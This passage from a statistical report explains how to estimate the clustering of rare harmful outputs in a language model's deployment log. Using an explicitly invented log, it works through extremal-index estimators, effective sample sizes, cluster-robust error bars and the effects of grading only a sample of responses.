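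The usual standard error is the inverse square root of N0/(1 − θ)² + 2N1/θ², which is about 0.08 for K = 3. That is optimistic, because it treats the flag rate q as known. In practice the analyst estimates q from the same log, so A is always close to N and the lengths of the gaps add almost no information about θ. Estimating both quantities together by maximum likelihood gives θ = N1/(N − 1), or 6/19 = 0.32, with a standard error of

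√(θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1)) = 0.11

### Testing the choice of K and u

The likelihood assumes that the shortened gaps are independent and follow the mixture. The thesis *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events* points out that this assumption fails when K is too small. Gaps within an episode then count as gaps between episodes, although they are much too short for the exponential part.

Süveges and Davison's test checks the model's fit by comparing two averages over the gaps. Each gap contributes a term to the log-likelihood. The term's slope is its score, and its second derivative with the sign reversed is its curvature. For likelihoods in general, the average squared score should equal the average curvature if the model is right. The test statistic is the squared difference between these averages, multiplied by the number of gaps and divided by an estimate of the variance. Under a correct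 model it has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is evidence of a poor fit at the 5% level.

In simulations with series of 8,000 values, one process had extremes that came in oscillating groups, so several ordinary values could separate two extremes in the same cluster. For this process, the test rejected K of 5 or less at most thresholds, and those values of K also made the estimate of θ much too high. A conversation in which harmful replies alternate with several harmless ones could cause the same problem.

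With fewer than 80 exceedances, Süveges and Davison found, the test rejects too rarely. The invented log shows how little it can then do.

| K | Zero gaps N0 | Nonzero gaps N1 | Estimate of θ | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 14 | 5 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

All three values of K pass, although one estimate of θ is twice another. K = 1, which ends an episode after a single harmless reply, even gives the lowest test statistic.

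A larger log brings a different difficulty, multiple testing. The review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) raises this objection to running a separate test for every combination of u and K. With six thresholds and ten values of K, about three of the 60 tests would reject at the 5% level even if the model fitted everywhere. A block of neighbouring rejections is therefore more informative than a single one. Süveges and Davison found such a block in summer temperatures from Neuchâtel, Switzerland. Based on the usual plots, the 98th percentile seemed a suitable threshold, but the test rejected this threshold for every K over roughly 1940–1965, so they used the 99th percentile and K = 4.

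A rejection could come from a small K, a low threshold, a flag rate that changes over time, or dependence that fades very slowly, and the test does not identify which. In simulated series with the slowest-fading dependence, the test rejected every threshold for K below 8.

### Estimators that use the highest score in each block

The estimators so far use only the positions of the flagged outputs. Northrop (2015), in *An efficient semiparametric maxima estimator of the extremal index*, uses the scores instead and needs no threshold. The starting point is the approximation from the beginning of the report, applied to a block of b responses with highest score M:

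P(M ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(bθ)

Therefore, V = −b log F(M) exceeds v with probability e^(−θv), which makes V exponential with mean 1/θ. The estimate of θ is the reciprocal of the average V over the blocks. F is unknown, so Northrop replaces F(M) with the share of responses outside the block that score no higher than M.

Berghaus and Bücher (2016), in *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index*, study a simpler version that has the same large-sample behaviour. For k blocks of equal length, it amounts to

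θ = k / (average number of responses in the log that outscore a block's highest)

If the responses in ten blocks were independent, about ten of them on average would score above a given block's highest. If high scores cluster, a few blocks hold most of them, so the other blocks' highest scores rank lower and more responses exceed them. An average of 33 instead of ten would give θ = 10/33, or about 0.30.

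This method assumes that no scores tie, but many graders use scales with only a few values. If every block contained a 7 on a seven-point scale, no response would score above any block's maximum, and the formula would divide by zero. Most blocks in a model's log may also contain no failures. In the invented log, 93 of the 100 blocks of 1,000 have no flagged output, so the estimate would mostly reflect the clustering of scores below the threshold. Longer blocks would reduce this problem but leave fewer maxima to average.

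For independent data, Berghaus and Bücher give a variance of 0.50/k with disjoint blocks and 0.27/k with sliding ones. However, standard errors that treat overlapping blocks as independent are far too small. Northrop simulated 500 sequences of 4,900 values with θ = 0.5. For sliding blocks of 245, this naive standard error averaged 0.007, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.088. A bootstrap that resampled stretches of the sequence gave a standard error of 0.087.

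The block length also affects how reliable a confidence interval is. Berghaus and Bücher simulated 10,000 sequences of 8,192 values from a max-autoregressive process with θ = 0.25. With disjoint blocks, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 3% of the time for blocks of 32, 80% for blocks of 64 and 94% for blocks of 128. With the shorter blocks, the approximation behind the method is poor, and the resulting bias is larger than the intervals allow for.

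### Resampling whole episodes

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the observed one. Drawing flagged outputs individually would destroy the clustering, so Ferro and Segers's declustering supports a bootstrap that keeps the episodes whole:

1. Decluster the log into C episodes separated by C − 1 long gaps.
2. Draw C episodes with replacement, keeping the gaps inside each one.
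3. Draw C − 1 long gaps with replacement and place them between the episodes.
4. Estimate θ from the new sequence.
5. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the estimates.

With a run length of 40, the runs estimator groups the failures in the invented log into six episodes, of sizes 8, 1, 1, 6, 1 and 3. There are 6⁶ = 46,656 equally likely ways to draw six episodes from these with replacement, few enough to calculate them all. Each draw gives an estimate of θ equal to 6 divided by the total size of the drawn episodes. The middle 95% of these estimates runs from 0.18 to 0.75, so the mean episode size could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.7.

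Even this wide interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The bootstrap treats the six episodes as fixed, so it doesn't account for whether the fourth should be split. It also cannot produce an episode larger than eight. Choosing the run length from the data again for each new sequence would account for some of the uncertainty about the breaks between episodes.

### Comparing the estimators

If the gaps are independent and follow the mixture exactly, the large-sample variance is θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1) for the K-gaps estimator, with a suitable K and an estimated flag rate, and θ(2 − θ)/(N − 1) for the intervals estimator. The second formula comes from a standard approximation based on the first four moments of the mixture. At θ = 0.3, the intervals estimator therefore needs about 2.4 times as many flagged outputs for the same precision.

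| Flagged outputs | Episodes if θ = 0.3 | Standard error, K-gaps | Standard error, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The difference between 0.44 and 0.30 in the invented log is thus smaller than one standard error of the intervals estimator.

Errors measured in simulations also include the bias from unsuitable choices. Süveges and Davison generated 1,000 sequences of 30,000 values from each of three processes, with between 300 and 1,500 exceedances per sequence. When the misspecification test guided the choice of K, the K-gaps estimator generally had lower bias and error than the intervals estimator.

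Berghaus and Bücher compared six estimators on 17 versions of four processes. The table converts some of their results into typical errors (root mean squared errors). They always used K = 1 for the K-gaps estimator. The sliding-blocks column shows results for the threshold-based estimator of Robert and colleagues.

| Process | True θ | Northrop, sliding | Sliding blocks | Intervals | K-gaps, K = 1 |
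|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-autoregressive | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Squared ARCH, a volatility model | 0.46 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| ARCH | 0.57 | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.145 |
| Markov chain | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.123 |
| Markov chain | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.050 |

Northrop's estimator and K-gaps each had the lowest error in six of the 17 cases, Berghaus and Bücher's estimator in four, and the intervals estimator in one. But K-gaps was by far the worst in some cases. Berghaus and Bücher suggest that its large error for the ARCH process comes from bias, because K = 1 is too small there. Northrop's estimator was never far behind the best in the five cases shown.

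These figures are optimistic for every method, because the researchers tried eight block lengths, or the corresponding thresholds, for each one and reported the lowest error. An analyst with a single log does not know which setting gives the lowest error. Ferreira tested the intervals estimator on sequences of 100 to 5,000 values with an automatic choice of threshold, and found it usable for some processes but badly biased for others, including a model of financial volatility.

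Newer work still uses these estimators. The 2026 review of threshold choice presents K-gaps as the main likelihood method for clustered data. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* recommends applying the intervals estimator to a long simulated run of its control system. Unlike a log of rare failures, a simulation can supply as many exceedances as the estimator requires.

### What to use with 20, 200 or 2,000 flagged outputs

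All the gap methods need the long gaps between episodes. If each of the invented log's six episodes came from its own conversation and the analyst pooled only the gaps within conversations, the five long gaps would disappear. The intervals formula would then give 0.19, which depends almost entirely on the gap of 40. Placing the conversations end to end, in order of start time, restores the long gaps. Two episodes from neighbouring conversations might then merge, but this is unlikely when failures are rare, and the analyst could spot it from the conversation IDs.

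**With about 20 flagged outputs,** the best method is to fix a run length in advance, read the transcripts and count the episodes. Computing the K-gaps estimate for two or three values of K shows how much the count depends on the run length, and the episode bootstrap gives a rough confidence interval. The intervals estimate varies too much to determine the number of episodes, and the misspecification test has too little power to be useful for choosing K.

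With about 200 flagged outputs, the K-gaps estimator is a good choice for the main estimate, with K based on what is known about conversations. This is enough data for the misspecification test to check K and the threshold. The intervals estimator is a useful comparison because it doesn't need K. If the two estimates differ by more than about 0.1, the analyst should look for a poor choice of K or a few exceptionally long gaps.

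**With about 2,000 flagged outputs,** sampling error is about 0.01 to 0.02, and a poor choice of K, or a θ that changes over time, can easily cause a larger error. Separate estimates by month and severity threshold would then be more useful than a single precise figure for the whole log. If the grader gives finely graded scores, Northrop's estimator is a good additional check, provided the blocks are long enough that most contain a flagged output.

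## From episodes to effective sample size

A log's effective sample size depends on what we are estimating, and it can be smaller than the number of episodes. The invented log has 20 flagged outputs in six episodes. These count as six independent failures for estimating how often failures start, but as only about 3.6 for estimating the flag rate, because two large episodes contain 14 of the 20 flagged outputs.

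### The dispersion ratio

In the compound Poisson model, let λ be the mean number of episodes in a stretch of log and S the number of flagged outputs in an episode. The expected number of flagged outputs is λE[S]. Their variance has two sources. Variation in the size of episodes contributes λVar(S), and variation in the number of episodes contributes λE[S]². Since Var(S) + E[S]² = E[S²], the total is

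Var(N) = λE[S²]

Robert gives the same variance, with λ = θτ. Dividing it by the mean gives the dispersion ratio:

D = E[S²] / E[S]

If every failure is isolated, D is 1. In the invented log, the squares of the episode sizes (8, 1, 1, 6, 1 and 3) add up to 112, so D = 112/20 = 5.6.

D is also the average size of the episode that a flagged output belongs to. Eight of the 20 outputs belong to an episode of eight, six to an episode of six, and so on. This average is higher than the mean episode size of 3.3 because large episodes contain more of the outputs. Similarly, when class sizes vary, the average class size is larger if you average over students than if you average over classes.

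In general, D = (1 + c²)/θ, where c² is the variance of the episode sizes divided by their squared mean (0.68 in the log). D therefore equals the mean episode size, 1/θ, only if all episodes are the same size. For the geometric sizes of the two-state model, E[S²] is (2 − θ)/θ², which gives

D = 2/θ − 1

With θ = 0.3, the formula gives 5.7, close to the log's 5.6. An analyst who has an estimate of θ but no list of episodes can start from this formula. Its result will be too low if the real log has more single failures and more very large episodes than a geometric distribution predicts.

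An independent count with mean M has a relative standard error of 1/√M. For a clustered count of N, the relative standard error is √(D/N). The two are equal when M = N/D, so N/D is the effective number of failures:

N/D = (sum of episode sizes)² / (sum of squared episode sizes) = 400/112 = 3.6

A single large episode can lower this number even though it adds flagged outputs. If the episode of eight had been one of 16, the log would have 28 flagged outputs, but they would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent failures.

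D also depends on where the analyst splits the episodes.

| Run length r | Episodes C | Dispersion ratio D | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 to 39 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 40 to 8,999 | 6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Splitting the fourth episode at the gap of 40 makes little difference, but a run length of 1 would make the log look more than twice as informative.

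D can also be estimated without declustering, as the variance of the flagged counts in equal blocks divided by their mean. The ten blocks of 10,000 responses contain 8, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 6, 1, 0 and 3 flagged outputs. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 8, so the ratio is 4.0. It is lower than 5.6 because no block happens to contain two episodes, which makes the counts less variable than random arrivals would. With ten blocks, such accidents matter a lot. (Grading only a sample of the log changes D too, as the next section explains.)

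The log therefore has at least two effective sample sizes. It is equivalent to nθ = 30,000 independent responses when calculating the chance that a stretch contains no flags, but to n/D, or about 17,900, when calculating the precision of the flag rate.

### Error bars for six episodes

The same log supports three quite different intervals.

| Quantity | Observed | 95% interval per 100,000 responses |
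|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs, if they were independent | 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| Episodes | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| Flagged outputs, allowing for clustering | 20 | about 7 to 56 |

The first two rows give exact Poisson intervals. These exclude any mean so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would have less than a 2.5% chance, and any mean so high that a count at least as low would have less than a 2.5% chance. The last row uses a normal approximation on the logarithmic scale. The relative standard error is √112/20 = 0.53, so the limits are 20 divided by and multiplied by e^(1.96 · 0.53), which is about 2.8.

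If there are many episodes and D = 5.6, an interval that ignores clustering would be too narrow by a factor of √5.6, or about 2.4. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true flag rate only about 59% of the time.

With six episodes, even the interval that allows for clustering is rough. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the ordinary scale would give −1 to 41, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, found the same problem on a 20-question benchmark, where the usual error bars for some models' accuracy went below 0 or above 1. Putting 3.6 failures into the exact Poisson formula and multiplying the limits by 5.6 would give about 5 to 54, which is close to the logarithmic interval. But Kaur warns against this kind of substitution, because exact intervals require a whole number of independent trials and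 an effective sample size is generally a fraction.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with two to 60 groups of related questions. With few groups, standard intervals missed their stated coverage even after a correction for clustering. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate did better. A common rule of thumb, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Cameron and Miller, is to have about 50 groups before trusting a clustered error bar. This rule is misleading for rare failures, even when a log easily meets it with thousands of conversations, because conversations without a flagged output add almost nothing to the estimated variance. In the invented log, that variance depends on six episode sizes, and one of them supplies 64 of the 112.

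### The chance of a clean stretch

As calculated earlier, the chance that 10,000 responses contain no failure is 0.14 under independence and 0.55 with θ = 0.30. This chance depends only on the rate of episodes, so the interval for that rate (2.2 to 13.1 per 100,000) gives a chance between 0.27 and 0.80. Although this range is wide, it excludes the 0.14 for independent responses.

Using the effective number of 3.6 instead of the six episodes would give e^(−0.36) = 0.70. This is too high because the probability of a count of zero depends only on how often episodes start, not on D, which describes how much a count varies.

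The expected number of flagged outputs in the next 10,000 responses is two whether or not they cluster, but clustering concentrates them in fewer stretches of that length. Among stretches with at least one flagged output, the average number is 2.3 under independence and 4.4 with θ = 0.30. An operator who plans staffing for incident reviews should therefore expect flagged outputs on fewer days, with more to review on each of those days.

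By the same calculation, a trial needs about 15,000 responses to have a 95% chance of at least one flagged output at this flag rate if the responses are independent, and about 50,000 if θ is 0.30.

### A log with no failures

If n independent responses contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Kaur applies this "rule of three" to safety tests. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, and with 2,100 prompts it falls to 0.14%.

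With clustering, the probability of a clean log is e^(−θnp), where p is the flag rate. Setting this to 0.05 gives

upper bound on the flag rate ≈ 3/(nθ)

For a clean log of 100,000 responses, the bound is one flagged output in 33,000 responses under independence and one in 10,000 with θ = 0.30.

A clean log contains no gaps or episodes from which to estimate θ, so the value has to come from elsewhere. An analyst could take it from an earlier version of the model, a similar product or a lower severity threshold in the same log. The analyst needs to justify whichever source they choose, because an update may have changed how long bad conversations last, and mildly harmful responses may cluster differently from dangerous ones. A value near the bottom of the plausible range is safer. Using the lower limit from the episode bootstrap, 0.18, would weaken the bound to one in 6,000.

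A log with no failures bounds the rate of *episodes* even if θ is unknown. Episodes are approximately independent, so the bound is 3/n. A developer without a good estimate of θ can report 3/n as a bound on how often failure episodes start, and explain that it does not bound the number of harmful outputs they produce.

Kaur suggests dividing n by a correction for clustered prompts, but notes that using the result in a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation. Dividing n by D = 5.6 would give a bound of about one in 6,000, whereas the correct bound under the compound Poisson model with θ = 0.30 is one in 10,000. The correction makes the bound too high by a factor of Dθ = 1.7, so here it errs on the cautious side.

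### Before and after an update

Suppose 100,000 responses before an update contain 20 flagged outputs and 100,000 after it contain 8. If the flagged outputs were independent and the update had no effect, each of the 28 would be equally likely to come before or after the update. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would then have a probability of 0.036, and many analysts would call the improvement significant.

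But if the 20 failures came in six episodes and the eight came in four, then by the same reasoning, the probability of ten episodes splitting at least as unevenly as six to four is 0.75. In that case, there is no real evidence that episodes start less often than before.

If D is 5.6 both before and after an update that changes nothing, a test that treats flagged outputs as independent will give a significant result about 41% of the time in large samples, instead of 5%.

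The test on episodes has its own weakness, because it does not account for changes in episode size. The mean size fell from 3.3 to 2.0. An update that taught the model to recover sooner after a bad reply would produce this kind of fall, and it would be an improvement even if as many conversations went wrong as before.

The analyst should therefore compare sizes as well. Suppose the four later episodes had sizes 4, 2, 1 and 1. Of the 210 ways to choose four episodes from the ten, 55 have a combined size of eight or less, so a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 26% of the time. Comparing the two flag rates, with an allowance for clustering, covers changes in both the number of episodes and their sizes. The logarithm of 20/8 is 0.92, and its standard error is √(112/20² + 22/8²) = 0.79, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. There are too few episodes to tell whether the update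 worked.

The periods before and after an update need to contain about 70 episodes in total to give an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the episode rate. At the invented log's rate, that means nearly 800,000 responses in each period.

### Corrections for known groups

Survey statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed, because people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. Their standard correction is the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues attribute to Kish. If responses come in groups of m, and any two responses in a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by

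1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even small correlations within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size.

D plays the same role for a log of rare failures. If conversations averaged 50 responses and each episode in the invented log stayed within its own conversation, a design effect of 5.6 would correspond to ρ = 4.6/49, or about 0.09. If conversations averaged 500 responses, the same six episodes would give a ρ of 0.009, because most pairs of responses in a long conversation would be far apart. An analyst therefore can't apply ρ from a product with short conversations to one with long conversations.

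A very weak correlation shared by all the data can reduce the effective sample size more than a strong one within small groups. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers the case where all judgements belong to one group. A comparison that would need 1,051 independent judgements needs 1,174 if the correlation ρ is 0.0001. If ρ is 0.001, no number of judgements is enough, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1,000.

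Cluster-robust standard errors do not assume that every pair in a group has the same correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for model evaluations whose questions come in related groups. In slightly simplified form, the squared standard error of an average score is

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ (over groups) [Σ (over responses in the group) (s − s̄)]²

where s is the score of one response and s̄ is the average score. Let s be 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, s̄ is close to zero, and the inner sum is nearly the number of flagged outputs in the group. If each episode has a conversation to itself, the outer sum is therefore about 8² + 1² + 1² + 6² + 1² + 3² = 112. The standard error is √112/100,000, or 10.6 per 100,000 responses, exactly what the compound Poisson model gives.

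The cluster bootstrap gives a similar answer by drawing whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculating the flag rate each time. The pool has to include conversations without failures so that the number of episodes can vary. Drawing six times from the six episodes alone, as the episode bootstrap for θ does, fixes that number and would give a standard error of only 6.7. For the invented log, the middle 95% of cluster-bootstrap results runs from about 3 to 44 flagged outputs. The upper end is lower than the 56 from the logarithmic interval, partly because resampling cannot produce an episode larger than any in the log.

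Rare outcomes can also make the bootstrap unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items, each with 84 responses, to test for an effect on harmful answers. The ordinary test gave p = 0.025, but the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples had so little variation in harmful answers that their standard errors became unreliable, and the paper kept 0.025 as its main result.

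All these corrections require the groups to be known in advance. When a log has conversation IDs and failures cluster only within conversations, a cluster-robust standard error is the simplest way to get an error bar on the flag rate, and it doesn't require choosing a run length. Declustering is more useful when IDs are missing or when one failure continues across several conversations. It also provides information that an error bar does not, such as how often failures start.

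### How much clustering matters in model evaluations

Miller compared cluster-robust and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the cluster-robust error to the ordinary one, and the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective number of questions |
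|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 translated questions | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less independent information. It has about 16 questions per passage instead of three, and the correlation within each passage also appears to be stronger.

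Repeated answers to the same prompt have a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With ρ = 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) studied conversations between pairs of models. In one comparison with five pairings, intervals from a cluster bootstrap were about 1.5 times as wide as intervals calculated as if the conversations were independent.

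Corrections of this size can change conclusions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) asked whether MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, has enough questions to separate neighbouring models in its top ten. Treating questions as independent left four of the nine gaps unresolved, while treating each subject as a group left six.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a deployment log, from 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Schessl tested whether measurements of each turn were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour. Of 65 associations that were significant in a standard test on pooled turns, 30 were no longer significant after a correction for dependence that included resampling whole conversations. In separate counselling dialogues, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances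 widened intervals by a median factor of 1.7. But in three other collections of dialogue, the correction removed at most 5.3% of the findings, so dependence within conversations does not always distort results this much.

Correcting for clustering made almost no difference in one large dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. Lee allowed for any correlation between votes on the same prompt, and the median ratio of cluster-robust to ordinary standard errors was 1.000. This was because more than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote. Users wrote their own prompts, so hardly any prompt appeared twice for the same pair of models. Lee grouped the votes only by prompt, so this check would not detect correlation between votes from the same user.

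The choice of group can therefore matter more than the choice of formula. Schessl's 202 conversations came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the data. The sample contains 202 groups for a claim about new conversations with these users, but only four for a claim about new users. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the same point about medical data, where 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people.

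Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, recommends grouping by the unit of randomisation, such as a passage of text with several questions. A deployment log has no unit of randomisation, so the nearest equivalent is whatever arrives independently, usually a new user and sometimes a new conversation. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating each user as a group when users rate several answers. In the paper's simulations, only cluster-robust intervals reached the intended 95% coverage.

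Grouping can also make a comparison more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out when the study compared models. Applying the design effect there would have widened the error bars when they should have narrowed. A developer can test an update the same way, by replaying the same prompts on the old and new versions. This removes much of the variation that makes two separate periods of traffic hard to compare, although replayed prompts may not show how users would have reacted to the new replies.

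Software now makes the basic corrections easy. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole groups. But Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found that none reported the dependence between test results.

### Which count answers which question

One objection to counting episodes is that each harmful reply may do separate harm. Eight replies that encourage a person in crisis are probably worse than one. If eight people use the same prompt to get dangerous instructions, all eight now have them, even though the model had only one weakness. Reporting either case as a single failure would leave out most of the damage.

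This is a good reason not to replace N with C in a report on harm, and declustering does not require doing so. The best estimate of the invented log's flag rate is still 20 per 100,000, and clustering changes only its uncertainty. As a record of what the model produced in that period, the 20 has grader error but no sampling error. The interval of 7 to 56 is for the underlying rate, which matters for predictions and comparisons.

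| Question | What to use | Invented log |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmful outputs did the model produce? | Flagged outputs, N | 20 |
| How often does a new failure start? | Episodes, C | 6 |
| How likely is the next stretch to be clean? | Episodes, C | 0.55 for 10,000 responses |
| How precisely does the log measure the flag rate? | Effective number of failures, N/D | 3.6 |
| How many people received harmful outputs? | Users with a flagged output | Unknown without user IDs |

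The number of affected people can be smaller or larger than the number of episodes. One user may have several unrelated episodes, and one faulty update may harm many users.

If a disclosure gives only one count, readers may be unable to answer the other questions. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that on four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produce harmful responses (0.33% to 3.09%), but they cannot work out the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. For a deployment log, publishing n and the list of episode sizes would avoid this problem. From "100,000 responses;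 8, 1, 1, 6, 1, 3", a reader can calculate N, C, D and every interval in this section.

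## When only a sample of the log is graded

Developers usually grade a random sample of responses because grading every one is expensive. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the flag rate, but it leaves out parts of episodes. A sample of one response in 100 rarely includes more than one flagged output from an episode of eight, so a flagged output in the sample usually looks like an isolated failure.

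### How sampling breaks up episodes

Suppose a developer grades each response with probability f, independently of the others. If the log holds N flagged outputs, the number in the sample, X, follows a binomial distribution with mean fN and variance f(1 − f)N. N also varies from one log to another, which adds f²Var(N) to the variance of X:

E[X] = fE[N]

Var(X) = f(1 − f)E[N] + f²Var(N)

Dividing the variance by the mean gives the dispersion ratio in the sample:

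D_f = 1 + f(D − 1)

where D is the ratio for the full log. This holds for any kind of clustering. It also follows from a lemma that Puig and Valero (2007) state in *Characterization of count data distributions involving additivity and binomial subsampling*. They show that random sampling leaves (variance − mean)/mean² unchanged. Since the mean shrinks by a factor of f, D − 1 has to shrink by the same factor.

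When a fraction f of the log is graded, an episode of size s leaves an average of sf flags in the sample, and leaves at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^s. At f = 0.01, the episode of eight leaves an average of 0.08/0.0773 = 1.04 flags when it leaves any. The sample's extremal index θ is the expected number of episodes that leave a flag divided by the expected number of flags.

| Share graded, f | Expected flags in the sample | Dispersion ratio | θ in the sample | Average flags from the episode of eight, if any |
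|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.6 | 0.30 | 8 |

A θ near 1 in a thin sample is therefore no evidence that failures are independent. The invented log contains 46 pairs of flagged outputs from the same episode, and a 1% sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both members of a given pair. With the same mix of episodes, an analyst would need a 1% sample of about 22 million responses, containing about 43 flags, to expect one such pair.

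Harremoës, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2009), in *Thinning, Entropy and the Law of Thin Numbers*, prove a general version of this. If you add up n independent counts from the same distribution and keep each event with probability 1/n, the result approaches a Poisson distribution as n grows, whatever the original distribution. For 100 logs like the invented one, graded at 1%, their bound implies that a Poisson distribution gives the probability of any outcome to within 0.13. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record only a few cells in a large network. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) shows that under strong subsampling the variance-to-mean ratio of the recorded activity approaches 1 or falls below it, however the network behaves.

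Could an analyst work backwards from the sample to the full log? Hall and Scotto, in *On the extremes of randomly sub-sampled time series*, derive the extremal index for sequences with randomly missing values, such as wave measurements from buoys that break down. In one of their models, the index after sampling is

θ_f = θ / (θ + f(1 − θ))

With θ = 0.3, this gives 0.98, 0.81 and 0.46 for the first three rows of the table, close to the values for the invented log. The formula is easy to solve for θ, but the answer is useless when f is small. At f = 0.01, sample estimates of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to true θ values of 0.16 and 0.50, and no realistic number of flags would be enough to tell those two estimates apart.

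Large episodes are easier to recover. Internet engineers try to infer the sizes of data flows from a sample of their packets. *Inference of Flow Statistics via Packet Sampling in the Internet* (2008) finds that rescaling the sampled sizes recovers the distribution of the largest flows, but sampling destroys the information about small and moderate ones. In a 1% sample of a model's log, an episode of 1,000 flagged outputs would leave about ten flags, which an analyst could notice.

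The same bias affects studies of disease. Epidemiologists treat tuberculosis patients whose bacteria share a DNA fingerprint as a cluster caused by recent spread, and patients with a unique fingerprint as cases of old infection. In *Sampling Bias in the Molecular Epidemiology of Tuberculosis*, Murray (2002) simulated outbreaks and sampled from them. In the scenario based on Sudan, 18% of cases were unique, but in a 10% sample 37% appeared to be. Sampling also made risk factors for clustering look weaker. In the worst case, one that multiplied the odds of belonging to a cluster by 10 seemed to multiply them by only 1.58. An analyst who uses a small sample to study which prompts lead to repeated failures should expect to underestimate the prompts' effects in a similar way.

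### This log and the next one

A sample can answer two different questions: how many flagged outputs this log contains, and how many the same process will produce on average in logs of this size. The estimate is X/f in both cases, but the error bars differ. With λ the expected number of episodes and S the size of an episode, the variance of the scaled-up count is

Var(X/f) = λE[S](1 − f)/f + λE[S²]

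The term with (1 − f)/f comes from leaving some responses ungraded. Apart from grader errors, it is the only uncertainty about this log, and it disappears when the developer grades everything. The term λE[S²] is the variance of N, as derived in the previous section. It reflects the chance that this log contains unusually many episodes, or unusually large ones, and more grading doesn't reduce it.

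For the invented log, λE[S] is about 20 and λE[S²] is about 112. The standard errors below are for an estimate of 20 and are given in flagged outputs per 100,000 responses.

| Share graded | Standard error for this log | Standard error for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10.6 |

The two terms are equal when f = 1/(1 + D), or about 15% here. Above that fraction, most of the uncertainty about the underlying rate comes from the small number of episodes, so a developer who wants a better forecast needs to collect more traffic rather than grade more of the same traffic.

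This has a useful consequence for a fixed grading budget. The relative standard error of the underlying rate is √(D_f/E[X]), so for the same expected number of flags, a thinner sample is more precise. Grading all of a 100,000-response log gives about 20 flags and a relative standard error of 53%. Grading 1% of a ten-million-response log costs the same and also gives about 20 flags, but the relative standard error is 23%, because the flags come from nearly 20 different episodes. (The larger log probably covers a longer period, so the failure rate has more time to change.)

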